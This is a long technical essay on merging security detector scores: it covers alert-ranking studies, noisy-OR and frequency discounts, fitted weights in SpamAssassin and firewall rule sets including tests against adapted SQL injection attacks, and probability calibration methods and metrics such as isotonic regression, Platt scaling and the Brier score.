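| many alerts occur close together (within about a minute) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 24% |
| many different rules fire close together (within about an hour) | 0.87 | 0.53 | 44% |
| its rule seldom fires (over a day) | 0.48 | 0.02 | 10% |
| its rule doesn't fire on a regular schedule (over a day) | 0.57 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Weighted mean of all five | 0.92 | 0.73 | |

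The rarity and schedule ideas sometimes failed Dawes's condition about direction. In one dataset, most alerts are either successful logins, all harmless, or web server errors, all caused by an attack. Even a rare attack can cause many alerts, and this one produced thousands of errors in two short bursts, so the malicious alerts looked common and the harmless ones looked rare.

To combine the five scores, Uetz and colleagues tried all 1,001 ways of dividing the weight among them in steps of 0.1 and kept the best for each dataset. Tested on the same dataset, these weights give a mean AUROC of 0.97, which is too optimistic because the researchers used that dataset's labels to choose them. The 0.92 comes from a fairer test, *leave-one-out*, which scores each dataset with the average of the best weights from the other seven.

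The weights therefore come from labelled alerts in the other datasets. Those aren't fully separate from the dataset under test, because six of the eight datasets form three pairs. Each pair covers the same simulated attack, recorded once by a tool that watches machines and once by a tool that watches the network. When one of a pair is under test, the other still helps to set the weights.

Uetz and colleagues don't report how plain equal weights perform, which would have been the most direct test of Dawes's result. When they left out rarity and schedule and refitted the other weights, the combination scored 0.93, so the three best components do about as well as all five. Combining them isn't always an improvement. On one dataset, severity alone ranked the alerts perfectly, while the weighted mean scored 0.90.

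The dataset with the lowest base rate has 44 true alerts among 9,186. If analysts review the top tenth ranked by the weighted mean, they see 43 of the 44, compared with an average of 28.6 if they rank by severity alone. In another dataset, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, the figures are 50 and 7.7. A random tenth of that dataset would contain about five, so severity was only slightly better than chance there.

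Those are big improvements, but the top tenth of the first dataset is 919 alerts in less than four days, and more than 95% of them are false. All 44 true alerts belong to one simulated attack, and an analyst could have discovered it by recognising any one of the roughly 29 that rank in the top tenth by severity. The number of alerts found therefore overstates the practical difference.

Only one of the datasets has background activity from a real company, and even there the researchers staged the attack. The weighted mean ranked its alerts almost perfectly, which is some evidence that the testbeds aren't unusually easy. But that dataset involves only six detection rules, so its alerts aren't typical of a company's alert stream.

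A more serious limit for many pipelines is the wait for later alerts, which lasts half an hour if a one-hour window is centred on the alert under review. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC of the weighted mean fell from 0.92 to 0.75. They consider this drop manageable, but it removes most of the advantage over severity alone, which scores 0.72 without any wait. The first alert of an attack has no suspicious history, so a system that has to block immediately is unlikely to match the results in the table.

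### When only the formula changes

Canale held the signals fixed and changed how they were combined. The data came from a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, but with 200 people, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack to the simulation, along with innocent activity that resembles them.

The main measure is the share of attacks found with at most ten false alarms a day. Alerts are counted from the highest score down until the false alarms reach that limit.

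| Formula | Attacks found with no budget | False alarms a day with no budget | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 61% | 399 | 2% |
| Noisy-OR, mild frequency discount | 62% | 290 | 10% |
| Maximum | 16% | 0.9 | 16% |
| Noisy-OR, agreement counted between detectors instead of rules | 58% | 78 | 18% |
| Noisy-OR, strong frequency discount | 62% | 30 | 49% |

Every formula except the maximum eventually finds about 60% of the attacks, but they differ in how many false alarms an analyst has to read first. Sums probably do so badly because busy but innocent users and services collect many small scores, which add up to more than the scores from a short attack.

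The version that Canale calls plain noisy-OR already discounts busy rules a little. It gives a rule with score s and f firings a day a weight of s/(1 + log(1 + f)), while the strong discount described earlier gives it s/(1 + f/10). With natural logarithms, a rule that fires 1,000 times a day keeps about 13% of its score under the mild discount and 1% under the strong one. A rule that fires once a day keeps 59% under the mild discount and 91% under the strong one. The strong discount therefore lowers the scores of rare rules less, and the jump from 10% to 49% comes from the larger gap it creates between rare and busy rules.

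This discount needs no labels, only a count of how often each rule fires. A model that Canale trained on labelled attacks still did better, finding 59% of attacks within the budget on fresh simulated data, against 45% for the strong discount. But using labels didn't always help. Likelihood ratios learned from the same labelled data, and combined as if the signals were independent, found only 37%.

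Adding exceptions to the rules also gives part of the discount's benefit, without merging any scores. Canale ran the ordinary rules for 12 hours, then silenced each rule for the users and machines on which it had fired during harmless activity, much as a security team would. These tuned rules alone found 52% of attacks within the budget. Feeding them into noisy-OR with the strong discount raised that to 63%. A team whose rules produce many known false alarms could reasonably add exceptions first and work on the formula afterwards.

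How quickly risk fades also mattered. Halving the risk every hour instead of every 24 hours raised the share of attacks found from 33% to 56%, because more harmless noise builds up when risk fades slowly. This half-life isn't part of noisy-OR, but someone has to choose it by hand, and a bad choice can do as much harm as a bad merging formula.

All these figures come from one author's simulation, in which every system keeps complete logs and the identities in them usually match up. On a simulated insider-threat dataset from another group, the formulas ranked in the opposite order. With at most ten false alarms a day, the mild discount found 46% of the insiders and the strong one 30%, while alerts on unusual behaviour found 53% without merging.

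The results were much worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a *red team* of testers had played the attackers. Among more than a billion logins, the strong discount raised about three alerts a day and found none of the 169 red-team cases. Canale's pipelines found attackers within the budget only once, after gaining a neural network that scores unusual connections. That success was a single alert, and its evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases.

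The discount for frequent signals contributed to the failure. A user logging in to a new machine was one of the few available clues, but signals of new behaviour occurred 32,000 times a day, and a rule that fires that often keeps about one three-thousandth of its score. There was little other evidence because only one kind of log was available.

Something similar happened in the simulation when employees installed new software. With 300 harmless new programs a day, detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%, even without a limit on false alarms. A common clue can still be the only one an attack leaves. An attacker might exploit this by setting off a rule many times before the real attack, although Canale doesn't test that.

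### A useful order, but not a probability

In both studies, formulas that gave little credit for repetition worked better. In one, counting different rules beat counting all alerts, and in the other, discounting rules that fire often beat adding up their scores. What was counted mattered more in both than the exact scores rule authors had assigned, roughly as Dawes would have predicted.

The results on rarity seem to conflict, since it was no better than chance for Uetz and colleagues but very useful for Canale. One reason may be that Canale uses rarity only to adjust other scores, while Uetz and colleagues tested it alone. Another possible reason is that some attacks in Uetz and colleagues' test set off the same rule thousands of times, which made the rule look common during the attack. Counting a rule's firings over a longer period before the alert would probably help.

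Neither study's rankings show whether the scores are accurate probabilities. Uetz and colleagues scale their five scores to average roughly 0.5, whatever the share of true alerts. If those scores were probabilities, we would expect about 4,600 true alerts in the dataset that has 44.

Canale states that the merged scores are not probabilities, although one of the figures makes them look close. With the strong discount, the system raises an alert when risk reaches 0.7, and about 62% of its alerts concern an attack. That percentage depends on the simulated company's rate of about 35 attacks a day. With one attack a day and the same number of false alarms, only about 5% of the alerts would be right, even though the threshold would still be 0.7.

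## How much is gained by fitting the weights to labelled cases?

A registry that has labelled packages of both kinds can replace its authors' scores with weights estimated from the data. The standard method is *logistic regression*. It describes each package by a row of zeros and ones, where xi is 1 if check i fires and 0 if it stays silent, and computes

log-odds of being bad = b + w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn.

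The constant b is the log-odds for a package on which no check fires. A fitting program searches for the b and the weights that make the labels in the data most probable. The result is still a sum of points, so a pipeline that already adds up hand-set scores can switch to fitted ones by changing the numbers in its configuration.

### What a fitted weight measures

If the checks are conditionally independent, the weights can be calculated directly from the detection and false positive rates. Each weight is the log likelihood ratio of the check's alarm minus that of its silence. The subtraction is needed because the constant b already includes the log likelihood ratio of silence for every check, and that term has to be removed when a check fires.

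| Detector | Alarm (decibans) | Silence (decibans) | Weight (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +14.8 | −3.9 | 18.7 |
| B | +10.0 | −2.8 | 12.8 |
| C | +6.0 | −1.8 | 7.8 |

Here b is −38.4 decibans. The prior odds account for −30.0 of that and the three silences for the rest. Three alarms add slightly more than 38.4, which gives the same 55% as before.

Fitting all the weights together becomes useful when detectors overlap. Suppose the registry adds a fourth detector that is a copy of A. Measured on its own, the copy also gets a weight of 18.7 decibans, so a package that sets off both gets 37.4 for one finding. A joint fit keeps the total at 18.7, because the two detectors always fire together and only the sum of their weights affects the score.

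The data can't determine how to split that total, so fitting programs usually add a penalty on large weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights (ℓ2) gives each copy about half. A penalty on their absolute values (ℓ1) tends to set some weights to exactly zero, which removes those checks from the sum.

Joint fitting can also give a negative weight to a check that fires more often on bad packages than on harmless ones. Suppose check X fires on 60% of bad packages and 20% of harmless ones. Suppose check Y fires on 30% of bad packages and 18% of harmless ones, and only where X also fires.

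| What fires | Bad packages | Harmless packages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X alone | 30% | 2% | 15 |
| X and Y | 30% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Neither | 40% | 80% | 0.5 |

On its own, Y is mildly suspicious, with a likelihood ratio of 1.7. But once X has fired, Y lowers the ratio from 15 to 1.7, so its fitted weight is about −9.5 decibans. That weight is correct for these packages, but it also lets attackers lower a package's score by adding something harmless that triggers Y.

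### SpamAssassin's scores

SpamAssassin, a mail filter, adds up the scores of all the rules that a message matches and by default treats the message as spam if the total is 5 points or more. Its developers used a genetic algorithm to set the scores in versions up to 3.0.0. The algorithm keeps many candidate sets of scores, discards those that sort mail badly, and mixes and alters the rest.

*Fast SpamAssassin Score Learning Tool* (Stern, 2004) describes a perceptron that sets the weights in about 15 seconds of computing time instead of several hours. It puts the weighted sum through the function 1/(1 + e^−sum), which gives a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights after each message to reduce the error. This is nearly logistic regression, except that by default it minimises the squared error. The tool also repeats good messages in the training data, with more copies of those that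 match more rules. A good message that matches three rules counts seven times. This should reduce false positives, but it also makes the output a biased estimate of the probability of spam.

Stern's program converts weights to points with the formula score = −threshold × weight / b. At a threshold of 5, detectors A, B and C would get 2.4, 1.7 and 1.0 points, so only a package that sets off all three reaches the threshold. The points also depend on the share of bad packages in the training data, because that share affects b. If the registry trained on equal numbers of bad and harmless packages and didn't correct for the base rate, b would be −8.4 and A would get 11 points, enough to block a package by itself.

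The labels come from volunteers. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes the full procedure as of version 3.1.0, in which about 15 people hand-sorted roughly a million of their own messages, ran the rules over them and sent in the logs. The developers then voted on the proposed scores. They largely trust the volunteers' labels, but *generate-new-scores*, the SpamAssassin script that now fits scores every night, deletes one volunteer's logs because the good mail seems to contain a lot of spam.

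A rule can have four scores, depending on whether network tests and a trained text classifier are on. In Apache SpamAssassin's *SpamAssassin score file*, a rule about the sending computer's registered name is worth 3.7 points when both are off, 1.0 with only the network tests, 2.3 with only the classifier and 0.001 with both. The network tests and classifier probably catch much of the same mail, so fitting the weights together moves points from the rule to them. A rule for messages that begin "Dear friend" keeps 2.6 of its 2.7 points when both are on.

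Some of the fitted scores are hard to believe. With the classifier on and the network tests off, a message dated 12 to 24 hours in the future gets 3.2 points, but one dated 24 to 48 hours in the future gets 0.001. Someone setting scores by hand would not choose those two values, which probably reflect chance patterns in the sample or overlap with other rules.

Apache SpamAssassin's *The SpamAssassin Challenge* lists limits that prevent worse results. In the 3.2.0 rescoring, the program could change 590 rules, while 70 had fixed scores. Some of the 70 had never fired, but the developers wanted them to count heavily if they ever did. For the other rules:

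- A rule aimed at spam can't have a negative score, because spammers would learn to trigger it.
- No single rule should score more than 5.
- A rule's maximum score depends on how reliably it indicates spam.
- A rule that fires on fewer than 1 message in 10,000 gets 0, because there is too little data to estimate its score.

To catch overfitting, Apache SpamAssassin's developers fit the scores on a random 90% of the mail and test them on the other 10%. According to the project's *Running the GA to generate scores*, the error rates on the two portions should agree to within a few tenths of a percentage point.

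### How SpamAssassin produces its scores today

The project later returned to a genetic algorithm, which now runs every night to score rules added since the last full rescoring. It uses up to eight years of good mail but only three months of spam, because spam changes quickly and the developers want plenty of good mail to guard against false positives. Of the four sets of scores, it fits only the two that exclude the text classifier, one with network tests and one without, and copies them to the two that include it. This saves work, but the new rules' scores then don't account for overlap with the classifier.

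Even an established project can run short of labels. In *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix*, the developer Hardin describes an April 2026 run that stopped because it had only 66,682 of the 100,000 good messages it needed. The failure also blocked every other rule update, including bug fixes. Hardin proposed keeping the existing scores for whichever set fails.

Developers still override the results by hand. In 2019 they cut one rule in the score file from as much as 2.8 points to 0.1 because it was "performing terribly". In 2021 they withdrew the fixed scores of two other rules after users reported false positives on kinds of mail that the volunteers' collections barely contained.

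Fitted scores also make a set of rules harder to change. Adding a SpamAssassin rule can change the best scores for the rules it overlaps with, so those rules may need rescoring. Virus scanner maintainers can add a signature without touching the rest because signatures work independently. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project* gives rescoring as the main reason new rules once took so long to reach users, by which time spammers had often moved on.

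### Fitted weights for firewall rules

SpamAssassin's records show how to run a fitted system for two decades, but they contain no comparison with hand-set scores on the same mail. Scano and colleagues compared fitted weights with hand-set scores for the Core Rule Set's 60 rules against SQL injection. They drew 25,000 attacks and 25,000 harmless requests at random from a larger collection, then trained on 40,000 of these and tested on the other 10,000. Attacks made up half of each set. The researchers recorded which rules fired on each request, and 52 of the 60 fired at least once in the training data.

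The Core Rule Set has four levels of strictness, each adding rules to the previous one. The table shows the share of attacks caught when the threshold allows 1% false positives. A random forest is a model built from many decision trees, and it can use combinations of rules as well as their sum.

| Level | Rules on | Hand-set points | Logistic regression (ℓ1) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
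| 1 (the default) | 20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 51 | 75.5% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 3 | 58 | 68.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 60 | 68.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

Fitting the weights gained nothing at the first level, probably because the missed attacks triggered none of the 20 rules. No set of weights can distinguish those attacks from harmless requests that also trigger no rules.

The benefit of fitting the weights came from the additional rules. With hand-set points, switching these rules on made detection much worse because they also fire on harmless requests. The threshold then has to rise to keep false positives at 1%, and attacks that match only a few rules fall below it. Fitted weights let the firewall use the additional rules where they help and largely ignore them elsewhere.

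Scano and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 45% over hand-set points with every rule on, which is their worst setting. A site that uses the default level would gain 7 percentage points, which is still a big improvement because the share of attacks missed falls from 7.5% to about 0.7%.

The ℓ1 penalty gave 18 rules a weight of zero without reducing detection. Scano and colleagues call these rules unnecessary for the task. I'd hesitate to delete them, because a rule can get a zero weight when another rule covers the same requests or when the attack it targets is missing from the data. The eight rules that never fired in training may be valuable if someone tries the attacks they target.

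### What the test leaves out

The balanced test makes false alarms look less important than they are. On a site where 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, a 1% false positive rate means that only 9% of blocked requests would be attacks with the fitted weights, and 8.5% with the default hand-set rules. Most sites would need a far stricter threshold, and this test is too small to measure one. SpamAssassin's scores are tuned for about 1 false positive in 2,500 good messages. At that rate, the 5,000 harmless requests in the test would produce only two false positives.

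Many of the attacks came from one testing tool, so a random split probably also puts similar attacks in both the training and test sets. The main source of harmless requests supplied only 458 of the 30,543 attacks in the collection, so the models may partly have learned to recognise where a request came from.

Canale shows how badly this can go wrong with a different kind of detector, one that judges program files by their raw bytes. It caught 99.9% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate when the harmless files came from familiar software-building tools. When the training data excluded all harmless files from one family of tools, the detector caught nothing at any false positive rate up to 1%, because it had learned what the tools' output looked like. A model that used structural features of the files still caught 99.2%.

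### Attacks that adapt

*ModSec-AdvLearn* (Floris, Scano and colleagues) adds a second dataset, whose harmless queries were generated by a program. It also adds attacks that adapt to the firewall. An attacking program repeatedly rewrites a request without changing what it does and keeps the versions that lower the firewall's score, making up to 2,000 attempts per attack.

The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate with every rule on. The first dataset is the same as in the earlier comparison, but the test sample is different, so the hand-set result also differs.

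| Weights | First dataset: original attacks | First dataset: adapted attacks | Second dataset: original attacks | Second dataset: adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set | 75.7% | 30.9% | 61.0% | 39.1% |
| Logistic regression (ℓ1) | 99.5% | 88.9% | 86.6% | 60.6% |
| Logistic regression, retrained | 99.6% | 94.0% | 84.1% | 79.9% |
| Capped weights | 99.5% | 98.3% | 82.6% | 58.7% |
| Capped weights, retrained | 99.7% | 98.4% | 84.2% | 81.8% |

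Fitted weights did better than hand-set ones against both kinds of attack but were far from safe. On the second dataset, logistic regression lost 26 percentage points when the attacks were adapted, and the hand-set sum lost 22. Floris and colleagues found that a similar fitted model put most of its positive weight on rules the attacking program could avoid triggering. Training only on ordinary attacks does not favour rules that are hard to avoid.

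Retraining on adapted attacks spread the weight over more rules, including some that the attacking program could not avoid and some that its changes set off by accident. This recovered much of the loss, and the test was reasonably demanding because the program prepared new attacks against each retrained model. But the program itself stayed the same, and an attacker with other methods might not set off the same rules by accident. The retrained model also kept some negative weights, which left the attacker room to lower the score.

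Capping every weight stops the verdict from depending on a few rules. The capped model worked very well on the first dataset, even without retraining. On the second, it was no better than ordinary logistic regression until Floris and colleagues retrained it, so a cap can't reliably replace training on adapted attacks.

### Attack types nobody had seen

Adapted attacks are new versions of familiar ones, but Canale's simulation also included new types. Canale tuned the rules when 16 of the 26 attack types existed, and wrote the other ten afterwards.

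| Method | Share found, existing types | Share found, new types |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned rules | 85% | 22% |
| Tuned graph fusion | 97% | 30% |

Graph fusion merges the rules' signals with noisy-OR and passes part of each signal's risk to connected users, machines and services. Merging helped with both groups but didn't prevent the drop.

Neither method learned its weights from labelled attacks, so fitted weights did not cause this drop. The tuning consisted of writing rules and adding exceptions for harmless activity. Canale's model that did learn from labels handled new types of attack better than the rules it combined. The drop mostly shows that a merging formula has little evidence to combine when few checks fire.

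In the simulation, no pipeline that kept false alarms within its budget could find bulk data theft that showed up in only one log. Canale then added checks that compare the amount of data read or copied with what is normal for that hour, and they found 29 of the 39 cases with no additional false alarms. No reweighting of the old checks would have found those cases. However, Canale designed the new checks for a known gap, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they would detect the next unknown attack.

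Fitting weights to labelled data can make a pipeline worse at handling new attacks if its operators then delete every rule whose weight is zero. It's safer to keep those rules running and record when they fire, as long as they use few resources.

### Between hand-set and fitted weights

A registry with few labels doesn't have to choose between its authors' judgment and its data. It can fit the weights with a penalty for moving away from the hand-set values:

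error on the labelled cases + (λ/2) × [(w1 − h1)² + (w2 − h2)² + …].

Here hᵢ is the author's weight for check i, and λ controls how strongly the penalty pulls the fitted weight toward hᵢ. The usual ℓ2 penalty is the special case where every hᵢ is 0.

The difference is largest for rare checks. Suppose an author gives a check a weight of 2 on the natural-log scale, which multiplies the odds by about 7. In training it fires only on bad packages, which the other checks leave at even odds. With λ = 1, the fitted weight is:

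| Times the check fired, always correctly | No penalty | Penalty towards 0 | Penalty towards the author's 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | undetermined | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | infinite | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 300 | infinite | 4.2 | 4.7 |

If a check has raised three alarms and all three were correct, fitting without a penalty gives it an infinite weight, which is a clear case of overfitting. The usual penalty prevents this, but it leaves the check with less than half its hand-set weight, even though every alarm was correct. Raising the weight from 2 to 2.3 is much more sensible. With 300 alarms, the hand-set value hardly matters.

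The author's numbers must be on the log-odds scale to serve as starting values for the fit. A severity score of 5 isn't, so the registry would at least have to multiply all the scores by a common factor first. If the author scored severity instead of evidence, the rescaled scores will still be poor starting values, and correcting them will take more labelled cases.

Restricting the signs of the weights is a simpler compromise. In the example with X and Y, banning negative weights sets Y's weight to 0, and every package that triggers X gets a likelihood ratio of 3. The registry can no longer distinguish packages with a ratio of 15 from those with a ratio of 1.7, but an attacker gains nothing by triggering Y. I think this is usually a good trade for checks that attackers can trigger at will, but a poor one for evidence they can't fake.

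Weights can also be small whole numbers, which people can add up and check by hand. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed a method that searches for the best whole-number weights, since rounding fitted weights one by one can give a worse result. In the running example, rounding works well enough. With 5, 3 and 2 points for A, B and C, the eight possible results stay in the right order, except that A alone (a 1.0% chance of being bad) ties with B and C together (1.6%). The Core Rule Set's scale of 2 to 5 may therefore be precise enough for many purposes, provided each rule is given the right number.

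Debatty (2020), in *How to aggregate scores in a multi-heuristic detection system*, compared two more flexible formulas, a neural network and a weighted average with one set of weights for the detectors and another for the order of their scores. A genetic algorithm can adjust the second set to move the formula anywhere from an ordinary weighted mean to the maximum. The neural network can learn more complicated combinations, but its results are harder to explain. In Scano and colleagues' test, the random forest could also learn complicated combinations but caught only about 0.1 percentage points more attacks than logistic regression, so a plain weighted sum was flexible enough for those rules.

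## How is a merged score turned into a probability and tested?

A merged score must be calibrated before it can be read as a probability. The registry takes packages with known labels, finds the share of bad packages at each score, and reports that share instead of the score. In the running example, this replaces noisy-OR's 0.88 with 55% and its 0.80 with 17%. The method is the same whether people chose the weights behind the score or a program fitted them. With fitted weights, though, calibration needs labelled packages that were not used in the fitting, and *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) recommends a third set for testing the result.

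Calibration can also show that a score carries little information. In *Classifier Calibration*, Yousef, Traoré and Briguglio (2021) studied 39,427 events that a security operations centre's rules had rated for severity from 0 to 5. Intrusions made up 5.8% of the events, and severity separated them from other events barely better than chance (AUROC 0.53). The calibrated probability of an intrusion at severity 5, the highest level, was therefore also about 5.8%.

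### Four ways to draw the curve

*Histogram binning* divides the scores into bands and gives every item in a band the share of bad items that reviewers found there. It assumes nothing about how probability changes with score, but each band needs its own data. Measuring a true share of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 labelled items, so ten such bands need about 4,000. With much less data, a higher band can easily get a lower probability by chance. Wider bands reduce this problem but give very different scores the same probability.

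*Isotonic regression* looks for the curve that fits the labels best, by squared error, among all curves that never go down. The usual algorithm starts with the raw shares and merges neighbouring bands wherever the higher band has the lower share. Here it is on six bands of 100 labelled packages each:

| Band, from lowest to highest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of bad packages | 2% | 8% | 10% | 3% | 30% | 60% |
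| After merging bands 3 and 4 | 2% | 8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 30% | 60% |
| After adding band 2 to them | 2% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 30% | 60% |

Band 4 has a lower share of bad packages than band 3, so the algorithm merges the two. Their joint share of 6.5% is below band 2's 8%, so the algorithm adds band 2 to the merged band, which then has 21 bad packages out of 300, or 7%. *Binary Classifier Calibration using an Ensemble of Near Isotonic Regression Models* (2015) describes the method as histogram binning with borders determined by the data.

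Isotonic regression needs less data than fixed narrow bands, but it is unreliable for the highest and lowest scores. If the three highest-scoring packages in the sample all happen to be bad, every later package that scores as high gets a probability of 100%. The method also relies on the scores being in roughly the right order. If attackers have learned to push their packages down the ranking, it can flatten the curve but can't correct the order.

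*Platt scaling* fits a smooth S-shaped curve with two parameters:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B)).

This is logistic regression with the merged score s as its only input. A is negative when higher scores mean more risk. Because the method estimates only two numbers, it can work with a few dozen labelled items of each kind. John Platt's original version also moves the labels slightly away from 0 and 1 to guard against extreme probabilities when labels are few. With ten bad items, for example, the target for each is 11/12 instead of 1.

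Platt scaling fails when the true curve has another shape, and more data doesn't help. In the running example, fitting the curve to the noisy-OR scores of all 100,000 packages gives A = −10 and B = 10.4, and a package with three alarms then gets a probability of 17% instead of 55%. This happens because noisy-OR squeezes the strongest evidence into a narrow range near 1, while Platt's curve fits only if equal steps in the score multiply the odds by the same factor.

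*Beta calibration* is more flexible, with three parameters:

log-odds = a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s) + c.

*Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) explains the family of curves as the likelihood ratio between two Beta distributions, which are flexible distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the formula returns the score unchanged, so beta calibration can leave well-calibrated probabilities as they are. Platt scaling can't, because no choice of A and B gives the straight line that maps every score to itself.

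The term ln(1 − s) happens to suit noisy-OR, which multiplies values of 1 − s. A silent package has a score of 0, whose logarithm is infinite, so a has to be 0 here. The other two parameters are enough to get much closer:

| Detectors that fire | Correct probability | Platt scaling | Beta calibration with a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 55% | 17% | 59% |
| A and B | 17% | 8.4% | 13% |
| A and C | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
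| B and C | 1.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| A | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| None | 0.014% | 0.003% | 0.013% |

*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies Platt scaling to the log-odds of the raw probability instead of the probability itself. Platt scaling works directly on points totals like the Core Rule Set's, which can exceed 20, but beta calibration needs them rescaled to between 0 and 1.

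### Calibrating detectors separately

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. A registry therefore can't get a calibrated probability by calibrating each detector separately and then averaging the results.

In the running example, an alarm considered by itself means a 2.9% chance that a package is bad if it comes from A, 1.0% if from B, and 0.4% if from C. The average of these is 1.4%, but the correct probability when all three alarms fire is 55%. When all three are silent, the average is 0.05%, more than three times the correct probability. The average is too close to the base rate in both cases because averaging doesn't add the detectors' evidence together.

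The proof for an equal-weight average is short. Let X and Y be two calibrated probabilities of the same event and Z their average. If a probability is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome (how far the two move together) equals its own variance. This holds for X and for Y. For Z, the covariance with the outcome is larger than the variance by

variance of (X − Y) / 4,

which is zero only if X and Y always agree. So outcomes vary more than the average implies, and two detectors that disagree more make the problem worse.

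Averaging remains popular. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, quote an earlier finding that simple averages of forecasts seem to do as well as more complex methods. Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through another fitted curve, based on the Beta distribution. This can correct the size of the probabilities but not their order, because the curve always rises. For example, the average of the three detectors' probabilities is 1.0% when only A fires and 0.5% when B and C fire, although the second package is more likely to be bad.

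### Calibrating detectors together

The alternative is to give all the scores to one logistic regression, which weights and calibrates them in one step. Yousef and colleagues tested this in 23,040 simulated settings with two scores each, and ran another 480 with a single score. They varied the shapes of the score distributions, how well each score separated the classes, how strongly the two scores correlated, and the number of labelled items, from 10 to 5,120 per class.

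With one score and few labels, Platt scaling and ordinary logistic regression did best on average, followed by isotonic regression. With thousands of labels, almost all the methods gave nearly the same error, with histogram binning slightly ahead. No method was best in every case, but Platt scaling is recommended for practitioners because it rarely did badly.

Joint calibration predicted outcomes better than either score alone in at least 80% of the settings with few labels, and in nearly all settings with more than 40 labels per class. But in simulations, where the true probability is known, the joint result was closer to it than both single-score results in fewer than 10% of the settings. Both findings can be right, because two scores together define a sharper true probability, which is harder to estimate exactly. The first finding matters more for a pipeline, which needs good predictions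 of outcomes.

Three tests on security data gave mostly similar results. On spam, the joint calibrator beat every single-score method except when labels were scarce, and on Android malware it was almost always the best. The third test used a network attack in which surveillance cameras flood a video recorder with messages. One detector, Kitsune, separated attack traffic almost perfectly, while Suricata's hand-written rules did no better than guessing. The joint calibrator learned to ignore Suricata's scores. When Suricata was calibrated alone, a score of 0 out of 5 meant about a 50% chance of attack traffic, because half of the calibration data was attack traffic.

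This is good evidence for combining trained classifiers but weaker evidence for combining hand-set scores. In the spam and malware tests, both inputs were trained models with an AUROC above 0.99, which Yousef and colleagues call atypical. The only hand-set scores they calibrated were the severity levels and Suricata's, and neither contained useful information.

### Checking the probabilities

A *reliability diagram* shows calibration by grouping items by their stated probability and plotting the share of bad items in each group against that probability. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. For rare events the axes should be logarithmic. In the running example, all but 130 of the 100,000 packages have a correct probability below 10%, so on linear axes nearly all the packages would fall in one corner.

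*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. Suppose group k contains nk of the N items, with a stated probability of fk and an observed share of ok. Then

ECE = sum over all groups of (nk/N) × |fk − ok|.

Large groups dominate this sum. Suppose a registry assigns the correct probability to every package except those with three alarms, which it gives 88% instead of 55%. Its ECE is only 0.00007, because just 22 in 100,000 packages have three alarms, yet those are the packages it is most likely to block. Small samples inflate the ECE, since chance alone moves each observed share away from the stated probability and makes even a perfectly calibrated system look miscalibrated.

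*Log loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the system gave to what happened. Confident wrong predictions raise it sharply. Noisy-OR gives silent packages a score of 0, and 12 of them are bad, so its log loss is infinite.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for bad and 0 for harmless. Lower is better, but when bad items are rare, a system can get a low score without finding any of them. If 1 item in 1,000 is bad, a system that always answers 0 is off by 1 on that item and by 0 on the rest, so its Brier score is 0.001.

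Splitting the score into three parts makes it easier to interpret. If o is the base rate and every item in a group has the same stated probability,

Brier score = sum of (nk/N)(fk − ok)² − sum of (nk/N)(ok − o)² + o(1 − o).

The first part is the calibration error. The second, *resolution*, measures how much the groups' real shares differ from the base rate, so a higher value is better. The last part depends only on the base rate.

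| Stated probability | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.001000 |
| Always 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 |
| Correct probabilities from A, B and C | 0 | 0.000105 | 0.000999 | 0.000894 |
| Noisy-OR score | 0.035530 | 0.000105 | 0.000999 | 0.036424 |

The three detectors are useful, but even perfect use of them lowers the Brier score by only about 10% compared with the base rate. Log loss falls by 35%, from 0.0079 to 0.0052, so it is the more sensitive test here. Noisy-OR has the same resolution as the correct probabilities because it separates the same eight groups, and all of its extra error comes from the first column. Its Brier score is 36 times worse than that of a system that always outputs 0, although a reviewer would much prefer noisy-OR's ranking.

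### The balanced Brier score

Uetz and colleagues didn't want their alerting study to reward a method for always answering 0, so they gave true and false alerts equal weight. Their measure is

1 − ½ × (mean squared error on true alerts + mean squared error on false alerts).

Higher is better. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.75, which they treat as the no-skill baseline, and always answering 0 gives 0.5. Their weighted mean of five risk scores exceeded 0.75 on all eight datasets.

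They describe the measure as a test of calibration, and define a perfectly calibrated method as one that gives 1 to every true alert and 0 to every false one. That also requires perfect discrimination, which few systems can achieve. A calibrated system that can't tell a true alert from a false one has to give both the same probability, between 0 and 1.

The equal weights also change the base rate. The measure equals one minus the ordinary Brier score, calculated as if half of all alerts were true. In the running example, the correct probabilities score 0.59, well below a forecast with no skill, because most malicious packages rightly get a low probability. Noisy-OR scores 0.87. The best possible score with these three detectors is 0.90, which a registry would get by calculating every probability as if half of its packages were malicious.

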